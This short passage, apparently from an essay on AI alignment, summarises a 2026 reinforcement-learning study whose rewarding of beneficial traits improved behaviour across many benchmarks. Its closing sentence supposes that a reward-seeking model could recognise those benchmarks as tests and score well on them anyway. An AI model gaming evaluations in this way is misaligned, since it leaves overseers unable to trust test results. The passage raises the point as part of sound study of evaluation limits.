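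Training can still improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But a reward-seeking model that recognised those benchmarks as tests could also score well on them.
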